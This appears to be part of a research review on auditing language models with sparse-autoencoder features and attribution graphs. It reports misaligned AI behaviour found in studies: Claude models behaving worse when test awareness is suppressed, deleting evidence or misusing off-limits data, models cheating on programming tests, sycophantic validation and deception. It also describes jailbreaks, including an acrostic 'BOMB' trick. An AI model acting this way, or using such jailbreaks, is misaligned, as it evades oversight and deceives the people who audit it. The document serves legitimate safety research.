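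These features were found by testing behavior rather than by reading labels, which may be why steering them worked. But keeping a key secret can be discretion rather than deception, and one flipped answer is a weak criterion. In Klerings and colleagues' refusal experiments, amplifying even random features turned 18% of harmful answers into refusals. The 112 are better described as features that, when strongly steered, can change whether a model discloses a secret.

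#### Activity without labels

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored labels. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and sorted the answers by whether the model made the trade, found it without executing it, or did neither. In plots of SAE activity, the answers where the model made the trade were separated from the refusals. They take this as a sign that overall activity carries information that the labels miss.

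The features behind the separation suggest that it reflects whether an answer places an order rather than whether it is deceptive. In the smaller Llama 8B model, the features that differed most had labels such as quantity fields in structured data, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Quantities and order code appear in answers that place an order but not in refusals. The sorting also didn't require a lie, since a model can trade on a tip and admit it.

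### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so auditors want to know how much of its good behavior depends on that recognition. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure this by suppressing internal signs of test awareness.

The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the final model with a version from early in its training as an assistant. On test scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most. They used this comparison to choose four features, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The top ten for the main set of scenarios also included features for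 word fragments, document formatting, colons in data files and JavaScript.

Six of the ten features were found less systematically, for example by checking what was active when the model wrote that it was being tested. One of these six is labelled "living in a simulation or dream". Feature numbers in this catalogue run past one million, so the ten make up less than 0.001% of it. None of the ten labels contains the word "evaluation".

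The researchers computed each of the last four directions without the SAE, by subtracting the model's activations on one short prompt from those on another. For example, one prompt stated that a scenario was real and the other that it was fictional.

#### What suppression changed

The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a company's AI agent, could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model said in over 80% of the scenarios that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then pushed its activations away from each of the 14 directions on every token.

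| Condition | Misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Ten random SAE features | 0% |
| Test-awareness directions | 0% to 8–9%, mostly 0% or 1–5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no steering | about 11% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The random features had a smaller effect on this and produced no misconduct. They are a fair control for the ten SAE features, since Anthropic gave the random ones the same length, but a weaker control for the four directions from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied.

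The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 directions, at steering strengths that the researchers chose to make effects visible, so it does not estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when it believes a situation is real. A result of 1% or 2% represents only one or two transcripts. The effect also varied between tests. Misconduct rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime, where the model had mentioned tests only 10% of the time.

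In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behavior, and the strongest effects exceeded those of random features. In one conversation, the model trained a system on user data marked as off limits while writing that this violated the stated policy. Because it broke the rule openly, the feature seems to affect compliance more than honesty. Anthropic found the same pattern more generally, with the steered model mostly going along with harmful instructions and not pursuing goals of its own. The comparison between training stages turned up no features for deception or secrecy, though the researchers don't take this as proof that none changed.

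The researchers also checked whether the four features from the training comparison predicted the model's behavior without steering. They had the earlier version of the model answer each of the 100 prompts ten times, because the final version gave too few answers that didn't mention a test. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. The four features therefore explain little of why the model misbehaves on some occasions and not others, even if suppressing some of them can change its behavior.

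#### Later models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It found modest increases in some misconduct, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other tests, as quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. In that case, it would also consider this in real use, and suppression removes a working safeguard. Thezvi thinks it shouldn't be very hard to test which explanation is right.

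In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, and that this had only modest effects on its behavior so far. But the effect isn't shrinking steadily from model to model. Anthropic had its Mythos model review another of the company's alignment assessments, and one of the main internal concerns in that review was that suppressing test awareness increased deception more than it had in recent earlier models.

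The newest figures, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, come from a different method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scored how clearly the model's internal test awareness was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

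The 43% is the share of transcripts in which awareness seemed to matter, while the 8–9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the rate of misconduct when test awareness was suppressed, so the two can't be compared. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. Suppressing the awareness in the same scenarios, with random features of equal size as a control, would give a more direct answer.

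## Ranking features by activation difference and by estimated effect

An auditor can test a few thousand features by steering, but a catalogue may have millions. Two methods help decide which ones to test. Activation difference ranks features by how much training changed their activity. Attribution ranks them by their estimated contribution to a particular output. OpenAI has used both to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad data in a narrow domain makes it misbehave broadly.

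### Activation difference in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 bad answers in one field at a time. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after this training, averaged each feature's activity over the tokens and questions, and took the difference:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

The researchers averaged the activation differences over nine misaligned versions of GPT-4o to pick 1,000 candidates from the 2.1 million features. They then steered GPT-4o with each candidate at a fixed strength, and a grader model scored the answers for malicious or illegal content.

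The researchers then ran a finer test on the 40 features that produced the most misconduct, trying up to 15 strengths for each. For each feature, they used the highest strength at which at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and they kept the ten features with the strongest effects. At one answer per question, the two rounds would take about 70,000 answers instead of 92 million.

The table lists the ten features with their ranks by activation difference. The last column comes from a second ranking, which the researchers made using samples of the training data instead of the 44 questions.

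| What the feature responds to | Rank on the 44 questions | Rank on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic speech ("toxic persona") | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm in reported speech | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic bad advice | 89 | 73 |
| Playing down something serious | 249 | 322 |
| Harsh reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fan fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| The opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
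| Mixed fiction and narration | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

None of the nine features whose activation rose most were among the final ten, and six of those ten ranked below 200th by activation increase. A shortlist of the top 200 would still have included the four features that steer misalignment most strongly. The size of the increase was therefore useful for making a shortlist but a poor guide to which features had the largest effects.

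The last column is relevant to an auditor who doesn't yet know what misconduct to look for. Eight of the ten features were still in the top 1,000, and the four strongest were in the top 100. But this method replaces only the ranking step, and the steering test still needs questions that bring out the misconduct.

#### Misaligned persona features

The toxic persona feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text and, in chats, on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. It distinguishes these jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues call it a persona feature because it seems to represent a character with consistent traits.

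They also found that steering the original GPT-4o with this feature made the bad answers in the training data more probable and most of the good answers less probable. Training on bad advice could therefore make the bad answers more probable by strengthening a character the model had already learned, which would also bring out the character's other behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with persona directions extracted before any misaligned version of the model existed.

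Different persona features can produce different kinds of misconduct. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with the feature for sarcasm in reported speech increased factual errors.

The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning of misconduct. Its activity rose when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misconduct score was still zero. Misconduct appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

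Wang and colleagues used the same method to find a feature related to deception. They trained a version of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. It scored zero for misconduct on the 44 questions, but it became more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have. They tested the 100 features whose activation had risen most, and the second most effective at increasing this behavior fires when one character deceives another. DeLeeuw and colleagues had little success stopping lies by suppressing features with similar labels. The two results are compatible, since a feature can produce deception without being necessary for it.

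Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They knew what misconduct to look for, a model could grade it easily, and the training was brief. Longer and broader training would change many more features for harmless reasons, like the JavaScript and formatting features that became more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Helpful assistant features

A search for features whose activation rises with training misses those that training suppresses. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, describes a test of the 1,000 features whose activation fell most in the misaligned models. Amplifying some of these features made the models behave well again. The ten with the strongest effects include several for advice and explanations, two for answers in question-and-answer text, and one for sad news.

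The feature whose activation fell most in the misaligned models, compared with controls, also had the strongest corrective effect. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. It responds to explanatory and instructional text, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Amplifying it brought both misconduct and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, while the other corrective features all increased incoherence. An auditor searching labels for safety topics would probably have missed it, because its label was "explanatory content".

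Suppressing the best corrective features in the original GPT-4o often caused little misbehavior. The misaligned persona features, by contrast, could make a model either more or less misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes the persona features as active drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protective. An auditor who counted only features that could cause misconduct as relevant would leave out many of the protective ones.

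Of the 2,000 features tested, the two searches together found 20, about 0.001% of the catalogue. Two of the protective features ranked 860th and 950th, close to the cut-off, so testing more features might well have revealed others.

### Repeating the search in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, ran a similar search on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after training both on bad medical advice. They took the average activation vector just before each model began its answer and subtracted the original model's average. They then ranked features by how closely their directions matched the result:

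$$s_i = \cos(\bar{a}_{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_{\text{before}},\; d_i)$$

This method measures the change in the activations directly, so a feature can rank highly even if it never activates in the SAE. Ten features per model were picked by hand from the top 200 of 131,072, based on labels, example texts and steering results. They included features for villains, sarcasm and psychological manipulation. Ablating all ten reduced misconduct considerably but didn't eliminate it.

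The selected features also became more active in models trained on good medical advice, though by less, so comparing a misaligned model only with the original mixes the effects of bad advice and medical training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by comparing two models trained in the same field, one on good answers and one on bad.

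In a study of four open models, only 7% to 27% of features changed in activity at all. A feature that is inactive on every test question in both models can't show a difference, so the choice of questions limits what this method can find. The researchers then used feature labels to classify the 200 features whose activity rose most and the 200 whose activity fell most. Most had no apparent connection to alignment and instead tracked things like conversation structure, prompt format or particular tokens.

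Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 candidate features per model, and 20% of them caused misconduct when amplified. Amplifying the strongest, a jailbreak persona feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while training on the bad data had produced them at most 35% of the time. The size of a feature's activation difference did not predict how well it steered the model.

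To test whether choosing features by label had helped, they also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same lists of features that had changed most.

| Model | Average misconduct, chosen features | Average misconduct, random features from the same lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Labels were clearly useful here, even though most of the chosen features had little effect. The comparison doesn't show how much the activation-difference step helped, because the random features had also passed that step.

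The features that caused the most misconduct weren't always the best for correcting it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the strongest ones did not consistently restore good behavior across training domains. The training method can matter too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, moved Qwen2.5 toward a misaligned persona direction, while training all the weights moved it away. An auditor can't assume the same features will rise whenever someone trains a model on bad data.

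#### Blocking the selected features

If a shortlist contains the features that matter, preventing those features from changing during training should prevent the misconduct. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *BLOCK-EM*. They started with the features whose activation had risen or fallen most. They kept those that could cause misconduct in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one, then ranked them by the strongest effect each could produce without making too many answers incoherent.

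They trained the model again with a penalty that applied only when a selected feature moved in the harmful direction relative to the original model. Across six fields, this reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model still learned to give bad advice in the intended field almost as well as without the penalty.

But with longer training, the broader misconduct could return. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had started to use other features or layers. So a shortlist can be enough to control a behavior under one training procedure even if it omits some features that could produce it. Their shortlist could also miss protective features like those in GPT-4o, because they required each feature to work in both directions.

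### Attribution

Ranking features by activation difference requires two related models, and the features that changed most may not be the ones that cause the behavior. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI addresses both problems by using a single model to estimate each feature's effect on an answer.

Let $a$ be the activation vector on one token of a prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation vector over many prompts, and $d$ the feature's direction, with length 1. The number $a \cdot d$ measures how far the activations point in that direction. Let $L$ be the loss on an answer the model gave, so that a lower loss means the answer was more probable. Removing the feature means replacing $a \cdot d$ with its average value, $\bar{a} \cdot d$. The exact effect is

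$$\Delta L = L(a \cdot d \leftarrow \bar{a} \cdot d) - L(a \cdot d)$$

where the arrow denotes the replacement. A positive value means that the feature had made the answer more probable.

Measuring this exactly would require a separate run of the model for each of about two million features. Attribution instead uses the gradient $g = \nabla_a L$, which gives the slope of the loss in every direction at once. The slope along the feature's direction is $g \cdot d$. Removing the feature moves the activations along that direction by $\bar{a} \cdot d - a \cdot d$. Multiplying the slope by the distance gives a linear estimate of the change in loss:

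$$\Delta L \approx (g \cdot d)(\bar{a} \cdot d - a \cdot d) = -(g \cdot d)\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big) = \delta$$

Suppose $g \cdot d = -0.2$ and $(a - \bar{a}) \cdot d = 3$. Each extra unit of the feature lowers the loss by 0.2, and the feature is 3 units above its average. Then $\delta = -(-0.2)(3) = 0.6$, so removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. If $L$ is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, the answer would become about 55% as probable as before, since $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$.

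A feature scores highly only if its activation is above its own average and it also makes the answer more probable. Ranking by the gradient alone would favor features that could produce the answer if amplified, including some that played no part in producing it.

To focus on one behavior, the researchers sample two answers to the same prompt, one with the behavior and one without. For each answer, they average $\delta$ over the prompt's tokens. They then subtract one average from the other and average this difference over many pairs. Features that make both answers more probable, perhaps because they track the topic or format, should mostly cancel out.

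#### Where the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope stays about the same while the feature returns to its average. It can be badly wrong if the feature's effect has leveled off. Suppose the loss depends on the feature's level $p = a \cdot d$ according to this invented formula:

$$L(p) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(p - 1.5)}}$$

At $p = 3$ the loss is nearly zero and the slope is about $-0.01$. If the feature's average is zero, attribution predicts that removing it would raise the loss by 0.03. The true increase is about 1.0, because the curve is steep between 0 and 3. An important feature could therefore rank very low. Methods that average the slope at several points between the two values reduce this error but require more computation.

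*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists other known problems, including effects that cancel out and a systematic bias from the softmax function, which turns scores into shares that sum to 1. It proposes a correction that accounts for how the slope changes. The version Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe also leaves out the SAE's encoder, so a feature can receive a score on a token where it would be inactive in the SAE.

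These errors may matter less at the top of the ranking. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), linear estimates correlated with exact measurements at 0.838 overall and above 0.95 within the top 5%. This is some support for using the estimates to build a shortlist, but a correlation doesn't measure how many important features they miss.

### Two case studies and a shared feature

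Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied attribution to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They used 35 pairs, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. At least nine of the top 15 had logit-lens words related to misconduct or outrage, such as "fraudulent", "murdering" and "immoral".

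Their second case was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, for which they used 148 pairs of answers. In both cases, they also listed the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered with every feature on both lists, suppressing it in the misaligned model or amplifying it in the aligned one.

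The attribution lists had more features that changed the behavior than the activation-difference lists did, and a larger average effect. This held for both kinds of misconduct and both steering directions. It is good evidence that attribution is the better way to choose features when only a few can be tested.

The comparison favors attribution in two ways. Attribution uses pairs of answers to target a particular behavior, whereas activation difference picks up everything that differs between the two models. The cut-off of 100 also disadvantages activation difference, since six of the ten features in the earlier GPT-4o study ranked below that, so a longer list might narrow the gap.

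The same feature, which the researchers call the "provocative" feature, ranked first by attribution in both cases. Of all the tested features, it also steered an aligned model most strongly toward either kind of misconduct, increasing broad misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the web text that activates it as emotionally charged political argument. Its logit-lens words include "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", and amplifying it makes the model write in an aggressive, inflammatory style.

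The researchers were surprised that one feature could cause two such different problems. The feature may mainly make answers more extreme, so a model might propose something violent in one conversation and agree too eagerly with a mistaken user in another. The steering results would fit this explanation, but they don't test it.

A top 100 from two million features is 0.005% of the catalogue. That figure doesn't estimate how many features matter, because the researchers chose the cut-off. A top 200 would have given 0.01%. A count in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* has the same problem. The paper sets its threshold for a causal feature at the 98th percentile of attribution scores in a catalogue of 16,384, so about 2% of the catalogue will count as causal in any model.

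### Choosing features that steer well

Both methods rank features for a particular behavior. Other scores measure whether a feature has much influence on the output at all, which could help an auditor skip features that have little effect.

Arad and colleagues proposed an output score based on a feature's logit-lens words. They amplify the feature on a neutral prompt and look at the lens word that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that word has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ words, the score is the change in

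$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

between the normal run and the steered one. It takes about one run of the model per feature. In two Gemma 2 models, requiring a score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the sampled features. The remaining features got the model to use their lens words more often.

Arad and colleagues report that filtering made SAE steering two to three times as good on an existing benchmark, but this compares their filtered results with the benchmark's published scores. Their own unfiltered runs scored higher than the published ones. Compared with those runs, the best threshold raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, gains of 86% and 21%.

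An auditor who filtered by output score could also discard important features. The lens words for GPT-4o's sarcastic-advice feature include "align", "mission" and "cycles", which have little to do with sarcasm. The feature could change the tone of a whole answer without making those words much more probable, so it might fail the filter even though it is one of the four strongest features for steering misalignment.

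Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, use a score that doesn't depend on lens words. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next word. In their main experiments, the score is

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{steered}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{normal}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely word. If steering raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is about $-0.47$. Features with large changes in either direction are candidates.

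| Model | Steering score, no selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper describes this as a 52.52% improvement over the output score. That number is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Comparing the scores in the table directly gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The maximum benchmark score is 2, so steering was still weak on average after selection.

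#### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of five types at six levels of sparsity. They scored each on how well a language model could use its feature labels to predict activations, and on how well its features steered. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

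With features selected by change in confidence, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each data point is a whole SAE, so the study doesn't directly show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better. But it gives auditors a reason not to choose an SAE by its interpretability score alone.

#### How much force a feature needs

Features also differ in how strongly an experimenter must steer them to get an effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict this strength from the features' directions, without running the model. They measured how similar each direction was to its 50 nearest neighbors, then found the lowest tested strength at which the feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points.

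Features with close neighbors tended to need a weaker push, probably because pushing one feature also pushes its neighbors. The correlation reached −0.546 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B but was only around −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. An auditor could use this correlation to choose starting strengths, but it's too weak to justify discarding isolated features.

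A loose steering test can also easily inflate the count of relevant features. Khan and colleagues chose features that fired more on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. All 300 they tested in each of two Llama layers eventually raised refusals by ten points, as did 73 of 75 in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. But they didn't steer with unrelated features as a control, and Klerings and colleagues found that amplifying random features can also cause refusals. Some of the 300 may therefore have nothing specific to do with refusing.

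### Reviewing related features together

When an SAE splits a concept across several features, some may rank highly while others fall below the cut-off. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found signs of this in Gemma-2-2B. They ranked features by differences between desired and undesired outputs and took the top 100. They then made 32 altered lists, each time replacing the lower half of the original with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the altered lists steered better than the original.

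One method starts from high-ranked features and adds others with similar directions from a longer list, giving less similar additions less weight. This improved the average result in all 24 comparisons, but the gains were often about one percentage point or less. The largest gain was in reducing toxic text with Llama-2-7B, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

Grouping features can also make them easier for people to review. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's behavior changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a strategy game of negotiation and betrayal. They ran the game transcripts through a different model with an SAE of about 262,000 features and looked for features whose activity changed as training progressed. A language model labelled these features, dropped the uninteresting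 ones, and grouped those that seemed to describe the same behavior. One group combined four features related to Napoleon, empire and royal titles.

To test a description, the researchers showed language models two short samples and asked which came from later in training. A description passed if it significantly improved the models' answers. Of the grouped descriptions, 26 of 29 (90%) passed, compared with 9 of 20 (45%) descriptions of single features. Some of that difference may come from dropping the uninteresting features first.

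The descriptions helped people less consistently. In a study with 32 volunteers, a description of players dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. A description about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several samples contained no foreign language. Each description had only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are rough. Yan and colleagues still conclude that descriptions that seem interesting and helpful can make people perform worse than having no description.

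Grouping features by description carries over any mistakes in the labels. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead groups features that tend to fire on the same texts. It measures how much knowing whether one feature fired helps predict whether another did, then links the 1% of pairs with the strongest relationship. An algorithm finds clusters of closely linked features, and dropping those with fewer than four members leaves 814. A cluster could combine a topic with its usual formatting, so an auditor would still need to check what each feature does.

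## Using circuits to filter features

Two features can fire on the same texts and promote the same words even if only one of them affects the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a model that answered "Green" when asked for the color of grass. Two features in its middle layers were active on the same token of the prompt. Both fired mostly on code about the color green, and the logit lens gave green-related words for both. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

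The two features feed different later features. The one that had no effect connects mostly to features for hexadecimal color codes, such as "#6dbe5b". The other connects to features for naming colors in various languages, including one that promotes the word "green". When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing the hex feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

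A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behavior. Researchers trace circuits to study these connections. An auditor who knew the connections could use them to choose between features with similar labels.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each node is either a feature or an SAE's reconstruction error. They studied how the model makes verbs agree with subjects, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A node's effect is the change in the model's preference between "is" and "are" when the node takes its value from the other prompt. They estimated these effects with gradients, kept the nodes whose effects were above a threshold, and then did the same for the connections between nodes.

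To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's score on the task, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the full model. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500.

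The comparison with neurons is somewhat unfair because the feature circuits include error nodes, each of which can carry a whole vector of unexplained activity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also argues that circuits made of neurons can be sparse. A circuit that people can read may explain much less. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

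They also used a circuit to filter features. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The circuit behind the classifier's answers had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them (82%) irrelevant to profession, for example because they promoted words associated with women. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. The circuit narrowed the features to a list short enough for people to read, but people still had to decide which ones were relevant.

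### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts excluded easy cases, in which the original model was at least 80% confident.

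The replacement model matches only half of the original model's answers, which isn't enough to study a particular answer, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back as fixed vectors. They also freeze the attention patterns, which control how much information each token receives from earlier ones, and the numbers that rescale the activations. The adjusted model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the added errors supply everything the replacement model fails to reconstruct.

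With those parts frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Adding up all the edges into $t$ gives its input, which determines whether it fires. The resulting attribution graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible next tokens.

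#### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the edges' absolute values and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of scaled edges, then

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence along paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on.

In an invented example, 75% of an answer's input comes from feature X and 25% from feature Y. Feature Z supplies half of X's input and all of Y's, and feature W supplies the other half of X's. Z's influence on the answer is $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.625$, and W's is 0.375. With X's 0.75 and Y's 0.25, the four influences add up to 2.0. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes as long as their running total stays within 80% of that sum, or 1.6. X and Z total 1.375, and adding W would exceed the limit. Pruning therefore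 removes W and Y, even though Y feeds the answer directly and Z doesn't.

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The table shows how different settings affected the graph for one prompt, in which the model had to complete the acronym of an invented security group.

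| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or the prompt's tokens rather than from errors, with more weight given to influential nodes. In a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors.

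If the default setting also removed 90% of the nodes here, the remaining 55 are about 10% of the nodes active on this prompt. If the graph came from the largest catalogue, they are at most 0.0006% of its 10 million features. As with OpenAI's top-100 lists, these counts depend on the cut-off. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and keeping 95% of the influence instead of 80% leaves four times as many nodes.

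### How much the graphs explain

A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of paths from the prompt to the answer that pass only through features. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders trained separately for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Unexplained input accumulates along a path. If features account for 80% of the input at each step, they account for 64% of a two-step path and 41% of a four-step one. Cross-layer features help by shortening paths. On another prompt, they reduced the average path length from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

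Ameisen and colleagues also ablated features in the original model, because neither score shows that it works the way the graph suggests. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. In separate tests, changes to the original and replacement models had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An auditor should therefore test any claim that an early feature drives a late one.

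Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a catalogue of 30 million features. They roughly estimate that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the features and edges are also "boring", in their word. In an addition problem, some features represent only that the prompt is about math, and others make the model more likely to answer with a number. The answer depends on both, but they don't explain which number the model outputs. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a small part of the network, mostly in early layers, can reproduce a model's most likely next words. So a graph could explain most of an output without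 explaining what an auditor wants to know.

#### Bomb features and refusal

Connections between features can distinguish safety features with similar labels, as one of Lindsey and colleagues' successful case studies shows. When a user directly asked for bomb-making instructions, features for bombs and for the word "make" activated features for making a bomb. These then activated features for harmful requests, which promoted "I", the usual first word of Claude's refusals. This fits the idea that many signals converge on a few late features before a refusal, but it is only one prompt.

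The researchers then used a jailbreak that made the model spell out "BOMB" from the first letters of other words. The model wrote the word and started to comply. Strongly activating a "make a bomb" feature on that word turned on the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features that respond to "bomb" more generally raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. Searching feature labels for "bomb" would find both kinds of features.

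### What a graph can miss

Error nodes can hide the part of a graph that an auditor needs. Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request with scrambled spelling for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

Freezing attention can also leave out the crucial step. Asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the model correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

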